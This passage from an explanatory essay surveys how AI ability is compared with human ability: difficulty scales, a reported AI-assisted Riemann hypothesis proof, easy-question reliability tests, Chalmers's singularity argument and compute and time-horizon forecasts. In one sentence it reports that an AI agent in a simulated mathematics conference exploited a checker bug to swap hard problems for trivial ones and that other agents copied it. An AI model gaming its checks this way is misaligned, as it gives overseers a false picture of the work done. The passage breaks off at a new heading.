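Here p is the probability that a randomly chosen person succeeds, and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a problem that one person in a thousand can solve has p = 10⁻³, so L = 3. A task that half the world can do is at level 0.3, and one that only a single living person can do is at about 9.9, since there are roughly 10⁹·⁹ people. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and L is undefined, so the scale can show that a machine has reached the human ceiling but not how far above it the machine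 has gone.

Romero and colleagues still use an earlier version of the scale, L = log_B(√B / p), for some of their calculations. It adds half a level to everything, so the one-in-a-thousand problem moves to 3.5.

No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so they estimated p from five existing sets of results:

- PISA, an international school test of 15-year-olds, with results from 57 countries;
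- TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for younger schoolchildren;
- ICAR, a free reasoning test that tens of thousands of people have taken, mostly young adults;
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of British adults who joined between the ages of 40 and 69;
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States.

They kept only questions that need no pictures. Then they gave a language model each question, the test-takers' success rate and a description of the test-takers, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. One PISA question gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace. Students had to work out how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres, and only 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. If the model estimated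 5% for the world, the question would be at level 1.3.

To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the same assumption. So the models' adjustments helped on ICAR but made little difference, or did some harm, on TIMSS.

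The errors on TIMSS also had a cultural pattern. For a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the predictions correlated with the real results at about 0.59. For another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, which is no better than guessing. This is a serious problem for a method meant to get beyond samples from rich Western countries. The final step, from the test-takers to the whole world, has no direct check.

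Romero and colleagues also had a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on scales from 0 to 5. Few of these scales fit a base of 10, in which success becomes ten times rarer with each level. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes, the best base was about 32, so success at level 5 is about a million times rarer than at level 1. For spatial reasoning the base was only 1.26, so success at level 5 is only about 2.5 times rarer than at level 1. A model at "level 4" on two of the original scales may therefore match one person in thousands on one and a large share of humanity on the other.

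After correcting for this, they report that current AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. They state this in their introduction without giving the models' scores, so the paper is weak evidence for it, but other findings also suggest it. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the physics problems without web access, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature.

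A world baseline can also be low because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated adults would. On many written tests, a model could score above the median human but below the median university student.

### Beating a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar in common use for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is to outdo tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work. An ASI may do this as millions of copies working in parallel. A system that matched individual experts in nearly every field but could not outdo the whole group would fall between AGI and ASI.

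The comparison specifies the year 2010 because people can do more as their tools improve. Someone with a spreadsheet can do far more than an equally clever Victorian bookkeeper could. Textbooks, search engines and now AI models also extend people's abilities, so without a fixed date, a machine could improve every year and still not pull ahead of people who use the latest machines. But fixing a date makes the comparison hypothetical, because no one will assemble 20,000 experts and take away their computers.

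Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs practically as well alone as it does with a large group of people. The definition is appealing because researchers could test it on real tasks by comparing the system's performance with and without human help. Genewein and colleagues think it may be much harder to meet than their main definition, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still improve the results long after the system had overtaken any unaided group. They reject it partly because its name is misleading. Even if human thinking no longer improved the results, people would still have to use the system to get work that they found worthwhile.

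Current AI agents do not seem to have made human researchers obsolete in physics. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a researcher would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and which mathematicians had failed to prove. The hypothesis says that all the important points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero lie on a single line. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

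The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted all of it. Alpöge put the proof at more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

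Here AI is compared with every mathematician who had worked on the problem in 167 years, a far harder standard than any exam. It is not quite the standard that Genewein and colleagues propose, because those mathematicians were never one coordinated team. AI also drew on human work, since models learn from what mathematicians have written, including their partial results and failed attempts. People might also have solved the problem without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI, and had a draft of about 900 pages when Alpöge made his announcement, though it was unfinished and still had a number of problems.

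It is also unclear how much of the achievement belongs to the machine. Alpöge described himself as working with Claude, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, asks how much his part mattered, which is the obsolescence question applied to a single problem. If a layperson could have obtained the same proof with the same model, the comparison would be between AI and mathematics as a whole, but if Alpöge's judgement was essential, the achievement was that of a very good mathematician using a very good tool.

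One success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A company might try its model on hundreds of famous problems and announce only those it solves. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this is less of a concern here because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test to watch. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) also describes an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a long-standing result about what fraction of the zeros obey it.

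Williams suggests that this sort of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check each step, which gives developers a clear signal to train on and lets a model discard its mistakes. A wedding plan is harder to check this way because it depends on how the guests behave.

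### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Days after the proof, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of questions that people find easy and that at least one leading model had got wrong. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

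The exam has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. Each family contains an original question and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times, without tools. From the results, they estimated how often a model answers correctly on a single try, and how often it would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

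Small error rates compound quickly under the second rule. If a model has a 99% chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it would get sixteen in a row right 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). With a 95% chance each time, that would fall to 44%.

| Who answered | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
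| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| One human rater | 90.8% (original questions only) | Not tested |

Nearly every model could answer at least one question in any family. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, saw its score on single questions fall only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to be right four times out of four, so its remaining failures were mostly questions it could not answer.

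Four people answered each original question on the exam with pen and paper, typically in about a minute. On their first attempt at the full pool of 315 candidate questions, they were right 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then removed every question that two or more of the four had got wrong, along with many that had other flaws, and the human score on the remaining questions was 90.8%. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try. So on questions chosen because people find them easy and models had failed them, the leading models were more accurate than a typical rater.

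The choice of questions also worked against the models, although most of the 18 came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not chosen because those particular models failed them. The test favours people, but the best models still do better than people on single answers.

Consistency is harder to compare because no one asked a person the same question four times. As a rough substitute, all four raters were right on 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), while GPT-6.2 Astra was right all four times on 97.5% of questions. The comparison is rough because the raters were four different people, and one person asked four times would usually remember an answer they had worked out, whereas the model starts afresh each time. The exam shows that models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

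It does show that people and models fail at different things. In the full pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. On the final exam, the models did best on mathematics and rule-following, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the scores is meaningful. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories people found easier tended to be harder for the models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting.

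More reasoning did little to improve performance on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues limited how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and rule-following but only three points on vision. Many of the human errors were slips that a second look would probably have caught, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

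### A jagged profile

Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, including some that look simple. It is the main reason why a single statement about human level tends to mislead. A person who can adapt a calculation about black holes to another dimension can almost certainly count mugs, but a model's success at the harder task may be very weak evidence that it can do the easier one.

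Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers use job interviews to test the skills that distinguish one candidate from another, and take for granted that every adult can perceive a room, follow a conversation and remember an instruction. That assumption is usually safe with people, but a machine does not develop as a person does and may lack one of these basic abilities while excelling at the skills tested in the interview.

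Human tests can mislead for the same reason, because psychologists design them for adults who share this common foundation. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising a puzzle from its training data, then fail in a new situation where a person with the same score would cope. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem in about 8% of the wrong answers on their exam, where a model solved the well-known version of a riddle and ignored the detail they had changed, or accepted a false premise. Three of the four human raters also accepted a false premise, naming a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never took place.

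Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 basic capabilities, from working memory to social understanding, by finding how demanding a task had to be before each system's performance broke down. They compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts her result at any height. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts does not, unless we also know how high the bar was. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so choosing a different company's model may matter less than knowing which abilities a job needs.

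They conclude that making an AI system's failures predictable may matter more than making them rare. An organisation can put a person in charge of the tasks it knows the system will get wrong. If the failures are rarer but could happen anywhere, someone has to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of a system that outperforms its users.

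## The argument that AI can exceed human ability in every domain

The leading AI models solve physics research problems that few people could attempt, but they still miscount everyday objects such as coffee mugs. These weaknesses may disappear over the next few generations of models, or some may be permanent. A longer list of things AI can do wouldn't settle the question, so people who expect AI to surpass humans in every domain need a more general argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set one out premise by premise, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument failed.

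### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will eventually create AI.
2. AI, once it exists, will lead to AI+.
3. AI+, once it exists, will lead to AI++.

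It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", a condition that covers disasters, shortages and decisions not to build such machines. The conclusion is therefore about what people and machines can do, and Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely obstacle to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

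Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. A simulation that behaved like an intelligent person would count as AI. A dualist could reply that a non-physical mind steers the brain, so simulating the physics would leave that mind out. Others, such as John Searle, argue that the simulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets Searle's worry aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that merely acted superintelligent would transform the world just as much.

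Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. We would not notice, since anyone who wonders about it must live somewhere the luck occurred. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this objection, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* Chalmers agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

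Emulation does little to support the second premise, because a better emulation is just a more faithful copy, and a perfect copy of an average person is still average. The premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. His example of a method that is not extendible is having children, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Machine learning is extendible, and the evidence for this is much stronger now than in 2010, since developers have repeatedly made models more capable with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. The premise would still fail if human intelligence were close to the highest level possible, or if every method happened to stop improving at our level, but either would be an odd coincidence.

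The third premise is the riskiest. It depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

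A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument. If we trained a superteacher who was better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because a pupil's brain can only absorb so much. Machines can have bigger brains, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the thesis needs evidence in each case. However, only the claim that machines will go *far* beyond us depends on the thesis, since a machine that beat every person at everything by 21% would already have exceeded us in every domain.

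It is also difficult to show that AI could exceed humans in every domain. Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a better programmer can write a program that is a better programmer still. Other abilities improve along with it only if they are closely enough linked to it. Chalmers calls the strength of those links an open question, and finds a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. A brilliant programmer might also be able to build a separate system with the missing ability. This possibility strengthens the argument, but its proponents still have to make the case for each domain.

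### The advantages of digital hardware

Chalmers argues that speed and numbers would make machines much more capable even if nobody could design a better mind than ours. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Genewein and colleagues list six physical advantages of this kind, all of which grow as computers improve.

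| Advantage | How it raises performance | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A model can read several books in seconds | Each mind |
| Processing speed | More reasoning fits into the same time | Each mind, if extra thinking helps |
| Memory | A model can keep more in view at once and memorise much of the internet | Each mind |
| Moving between machines | A system can switch to a faster or more efficient computer | Each mind, indirectly |
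| Exact copying | A trained system can start again elsewhere with all it has learned | The number of minds |
| Shared experience | Every copy can learn from what one copy did | Both |

Faster processing helps less if further computation soon stops improving a system's answers. Genewein and colleagues note that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they get more computing power for a single question.

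Copies help most when success is rare but easy to recognise. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the copies' attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 copies will succeed (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). But identical systems tend to make the same mistakes, and extra copies don't help when the chance of success is zero. On Google's exam of easy questions, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were on questions it could not answer at all. Copies can also divide a large project between them, as a company does, but Genewein and colleagues think it is still unclear how many kinds of work can be divided this way.

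Of the six, shared experience is the least like anything humans have. A surgeon with thirty years' practice can describe what she knows, but her students still need years of their own. A thousand copies of a neural network can each practise a different operation and compute how their weights should change. Developers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from all thousand operations. Records of another agent's actions are less useful on their own, because they may leave out the information that agent had when it acted.

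Brains have some advantages too. Genewein and colleagues point out that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. People might hope to catch up by connecting their brains directly to computers, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) warns that increasing the capacity of such a connection may not increase the rate of meaningful human communication to the same degree.

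These advantages make a strong case that a machine equal to us would soon be ahead. They are much weaker evidence that a machine can equal us, since speed only helps a system that can already do the task. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, find that machines already exceed people in essentially every processing trait that psychologists have linked to intelligence, such as speed and memory. They attribute the remaining limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. The main objections to the argument also concern something that machines might lack altogether.

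### Learning from human text

Language models learn mostly by predicting what people have written, which might limit them to what people know. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if developers trained a modern model on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science. It seems very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that human text is running out, and that training models on the output of other models creates an "echo chamber" that amplifies errors.

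Go provides a clear case of a machine learning without human examples. Speaks (2018), in *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, describes how DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of a game and had it play against itself. The program used its current evaluations to search for good moves, adjusted those evaluations to match the results of the search and of the games, and repeated the process. It became the strongest Go player in the world. After four hours of similar training in chess, it was better than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by brute force. In both Go and chess, it developed styles unlike those of human players.

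AlphaZero shows that a learning machine can surpass its makers, but Go is unusually easy for a machine to learn because its rules allow unlimited practice and settle who won every game. Recent proofs are a better test for language models, which, unlike AlphaZero, learn from human text. Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Levent Alpöge guided the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Genewein and colleagues mention several other results, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. In mathematics, learning from human text has not limited AI to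 what humans already knew.

It may still confine AI to human concepts. In a 2023 talk cited in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, distinguished three tiers of creativity: interpolation between known examples, extrapolation beyond them, and invention. AlphaZero went beyond every human game of Go, but people invented Go. Similarly, Claude helped to prove a conjecture, but Bernhard Riemann had framed it in 1859. The proof might contain valuable new concepts, but it will be hard to tell. Alpöge called his own attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to the writer Alberto Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

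Models that train on whatever they produce risk becoming an echo chamber. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that such training leads to a plateau or even makes models worse. Training can avoid this when something outside the model, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker or an experiment, separates good output from bad, because this adds information the model did not have. The echo chamber objection is therefore strongest where no reliable check exists, as with wise policy or good fiction. Even formal checks can fail. In one simulated mathematics conference, an AI agent found a bug that let it replace hard problems with trivial ones, and others copied the trick, though some agents protested.

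The model with no modern science could not reach general relativity by reading alone, but neither could anyone in 1650. People needed more than two centuries of telescopes, measurements and arguments to get there. The thought experiment shows that reading is not enough, but it leaves open what a machine could do with instruments and time.

### Bodies, narrow channels and the abstraction barrier

Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, locates the difference between human and machine intelligence in how much of its own thinking each can share. He defines

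embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate.

Lawrence uses one estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, about 10¹⁸ operations per second, as a proxy for human computing power. People can talk or read at no more than about 100 bits per second, so their ratio of computation to communication is around 10¹⁶. A desktop computer, with 10¹⁰ operations and 10⁹ bits per second, has a ratio of 10. In a more recent talk, Lawrence (2026) put the human communication rate at 2,000 bits per minute and the machine's at 600 billion. He compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres because people can compute far more than they can communicate.

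People can say so little of what they think that they have to model what others know and want. Lawrence describes a man who comes home, sees his partner silent on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows that her mother has died. The sound of the kettle carries almost no information, and its meaning comes from what they understand about each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also links the human talent for cooperation to the need to compress thoughts into speech. A machine that can send all its data may never need such models or abstractions, and so may never form them.

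That is a good reason to expect machines to think differently, but a weaker reason to expect them to think worse, since a system might acquire an ability it doesn't need. Developers could restrict how much their systems can store or send, and training a model to predict text already rewards it for finding compact patterns. Lawrence's ratio is also rough, as he acknowledges, because nobody knows how to measure the brain's computing power.

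Genewein and colleagues discuss a more radical version of the worry, the "abstraction barrier", which comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, and someone has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1. Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that dividing the physical world into meaningful symbols in this way always requires an "experiencing" agent, a mapmaker. If so, a computer can recombine concepts that people have already turned into symbols, but it could not discover fundamentally new ones by computation alone.

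*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that Lerchner mainly argues against the claim that machines can be conscious. Someone could accept everything he says about consciousness and still expect machines to outperform people, because the barrier also depends on a further claim, that only a conscious being can form useful new concepts. That claim has not yet been decisively tested. A convincing counterexample would be a system that built a new scientific concept from raw sensor readings and used it to make better predictions. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier kept each system near human level, very large groups of systems might still far exceed that level.

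Several of Chalmers's critics made related points about the role of bodies and culture in intelligence. He replied that if these are essential, engineers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent beings, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain. This would cost more and probably take longer, but it would not change the conclusion.

### Understanding that no program could have

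In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so human understanding cannot consist of running a program. Penrose suspects that the brain uses undiscovered, non-computable physics.

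The usual reply is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent. A machine given that information could reach the same conclusion. Neither can prove its own consistency, and people, who often hold contradictory beliefs, have no grounds to claim that they can.

Chalmers adds that even if Penrose were right, the brain would still be a physical system, and engineers could build a device that used the same physics. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an ordinary computer can never create something beyond the power of all ordinary computers. Chalmers answered that it could do so by manipulating physical processes outside itself. It might also not need to, since Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the limit of what ordinary computation can achieve. Recent progress also counts against Penrose's view. If human understanding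 had a non-computable ingredient, one would expect programs to struggle most at research mathematics, but it is now among their best subjects.

### Tasks that include a person

Some tasks require a human by definition. No machine can win a women's marathon, testify to what it was like to survive a famine, or be somebody's grandfather. A robot could make the hot drink in Lawrence's story, perhaps better than a person would, but the gesture matters because of who makes it. Penguin describes Lawrence's book *The Atomic Human* as slicing away the parts of human intelligence that machines can replace until an indivisible core is left.

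These tasks are exceptions to "every domain", but they don't show that AI lacks an ability. A machine could in principle run faster, write better history and give sounder advice than a human, and still not qualify. The claim that AI will surpass us at everything is more plausible if it covers only tasks defined by their results. Many jobs include both kinds of task. A patient might accept any correct diagnosis, including one made by a machine, but want to hear it from a person.

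### Limits on any mind

A machine that exceeded people at every task of that kind would still be far from all-knowing. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future. Lawrence points out that such a being would need a perfect model, complete data and unlimited computation, and that Laplace knew this was out of reach. Genewein and colleagues classify the obstacles in more detail.

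- **Physics.** No signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This leaves plenty of room above us. On the brain's 20 watts, a machine could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or about 7,000 for each operation in Lawrence's estimate for the brain.
- **Real time.** Suppose a research project needs four years of thought and six years of waiting for experiments. A mind a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in a day and a half and still waits six years, unless it can design better experiments or simulate them accurately.
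- **Computational complexity.** For some problems, the only known methods take about twice as long with each extra element. A computer a million times faster can then handle only 20 more elements, because 2²⁰ is about a million.
- **Undecidability.** No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.
- **Missing information.** If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise buy only about 20 more days of useful forecasts.

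These limits apply to people as well, so they do not by themselves keep AI from surpassing us. But AI cannot surpass us in domains where people already perform as well as possible. Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. It also could not predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time.

In other cases, we can infer little from the limits about what a machine could achieve. No realistic computer could play perfect chess, but imperfect programs beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Some of the limits are also less certain than they sound, because complexity theorists rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. AI models have produced candidate refutations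 of one of these assumptions, the exponential time hypothesis.

Control is even harder to achieve than knowledge. A machine that knew how to build a fusion reactor would also need materials, energy, time and probably someone's permission. It might still gain a great deal of power without being perfect, just as a chess program can win by playing better than its opponent.

### The premises that hold and the domains in dispute

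Chalmers's first two premises are well supported as claims about what is possible. Anyone who rejects the first has to identify a part of human performance that no physical device could reproduce, and the candidates so far are speculative. The record of machine learning and the physical advantages of computers support the second. The third is much less certain, because nobody knows whether gains in intelligence keep producing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence.

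The case that AI can exceed people is strongest in mathematics, programming, games and other work that can be reliably checked. It is still disputed in ethics, politics and the arts, where people disagree about what better performance would be and training has no clear signal to follow. It is also disputed for inventing new scientific concepts, where no one has fully answered the objection that learning from human data limits AI to human ability. AI is behind people in physical and social skills today, but the arguments that it must stay behind mostly concern current methods of building AI, which developers can change.

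## How fast AI could pass human ability

Even if machines can exceed people at everything, it might take them decades or only a year or two. In 2010, Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human level, while some people now think superintelligence could arrive within a year. Much of the disagreement arises because some forecasters extrapolate from growth in AI's inputs, such as chips and money, while others extrapolate from its test scores. The shortest forecasts also include a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

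### Chips, money and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of AI's inputs from three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade. Algorithms have improved so that each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. Researchers found this partly by measuring how much computation newer programs need to match AlexNet, which set a record in 2012 for recognising objects in photographs.

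Multiplying the three gives the growth of effective compute, which is computing power times the gain from better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year.

Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten and stress that every factor is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain from algorithms is closer to 6 than 3, which would double the total.

If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. Growth is very unlikely to stay that fast for that long, because spending would have to rise more than 9,000-fold. Starting from $100 billion a year, annual spending would reach several times the output of the world economy.

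Chips and algorithms could keep improving after spending levels off. Using cautious assumptions, Genewein and colleagues calculate that these improvements alone would cut the cost of a given AI job by three quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Work that only a rich company can afford today would become cheap even if the best models never improved.

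The best models may not improve as fast as effective compute grows. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points to a test score, then growing compute tenfold each year raises the score by a steady ten points a year. If ability instead rose in proportion to compute, it would also grow tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model improves with more computation. These have often worked well for models much larger than the ones used to fit them, but they have failed in some settings. Companies might also use much of the new computing power to serve customers instead of training better models.

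### The length of task that AI can finish

Measuring what models can do avoids some of this guesswork. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks they can finish, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

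A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance on each one varies. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

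METR (2026) estimates that AI models' time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. These rates equal growth of about 3.6 and 7 times a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. Models would reach it in early 2030 at the slower rate, or in autumn 2028 at the faster one.

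The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 long tasks and had timed people on just five of them. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. However, the two ends of the interval are only 3.6 doublings apart, so at the faster rate the dates projected from them differ by about 16 months. The choice of doubling time makes about the same difference.

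The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If people's times are all wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

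A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range around 2023 and 2024, so part of the faster growth since 2023 may come from the scale rather than from faster improvement in AI.

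METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

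The largest doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of the trend with data from real research inside OpenAI and Google. He projects that the best models will have a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would imply internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he uses each company's own models instead of the best overall, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

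A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, so if horizons in real work grew at METR's faster rate, they would lag by less than two years. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is a bigger problem for the projections. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Critics have replied that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. Naam could not check the second point because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

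### An index that rises in a straight line

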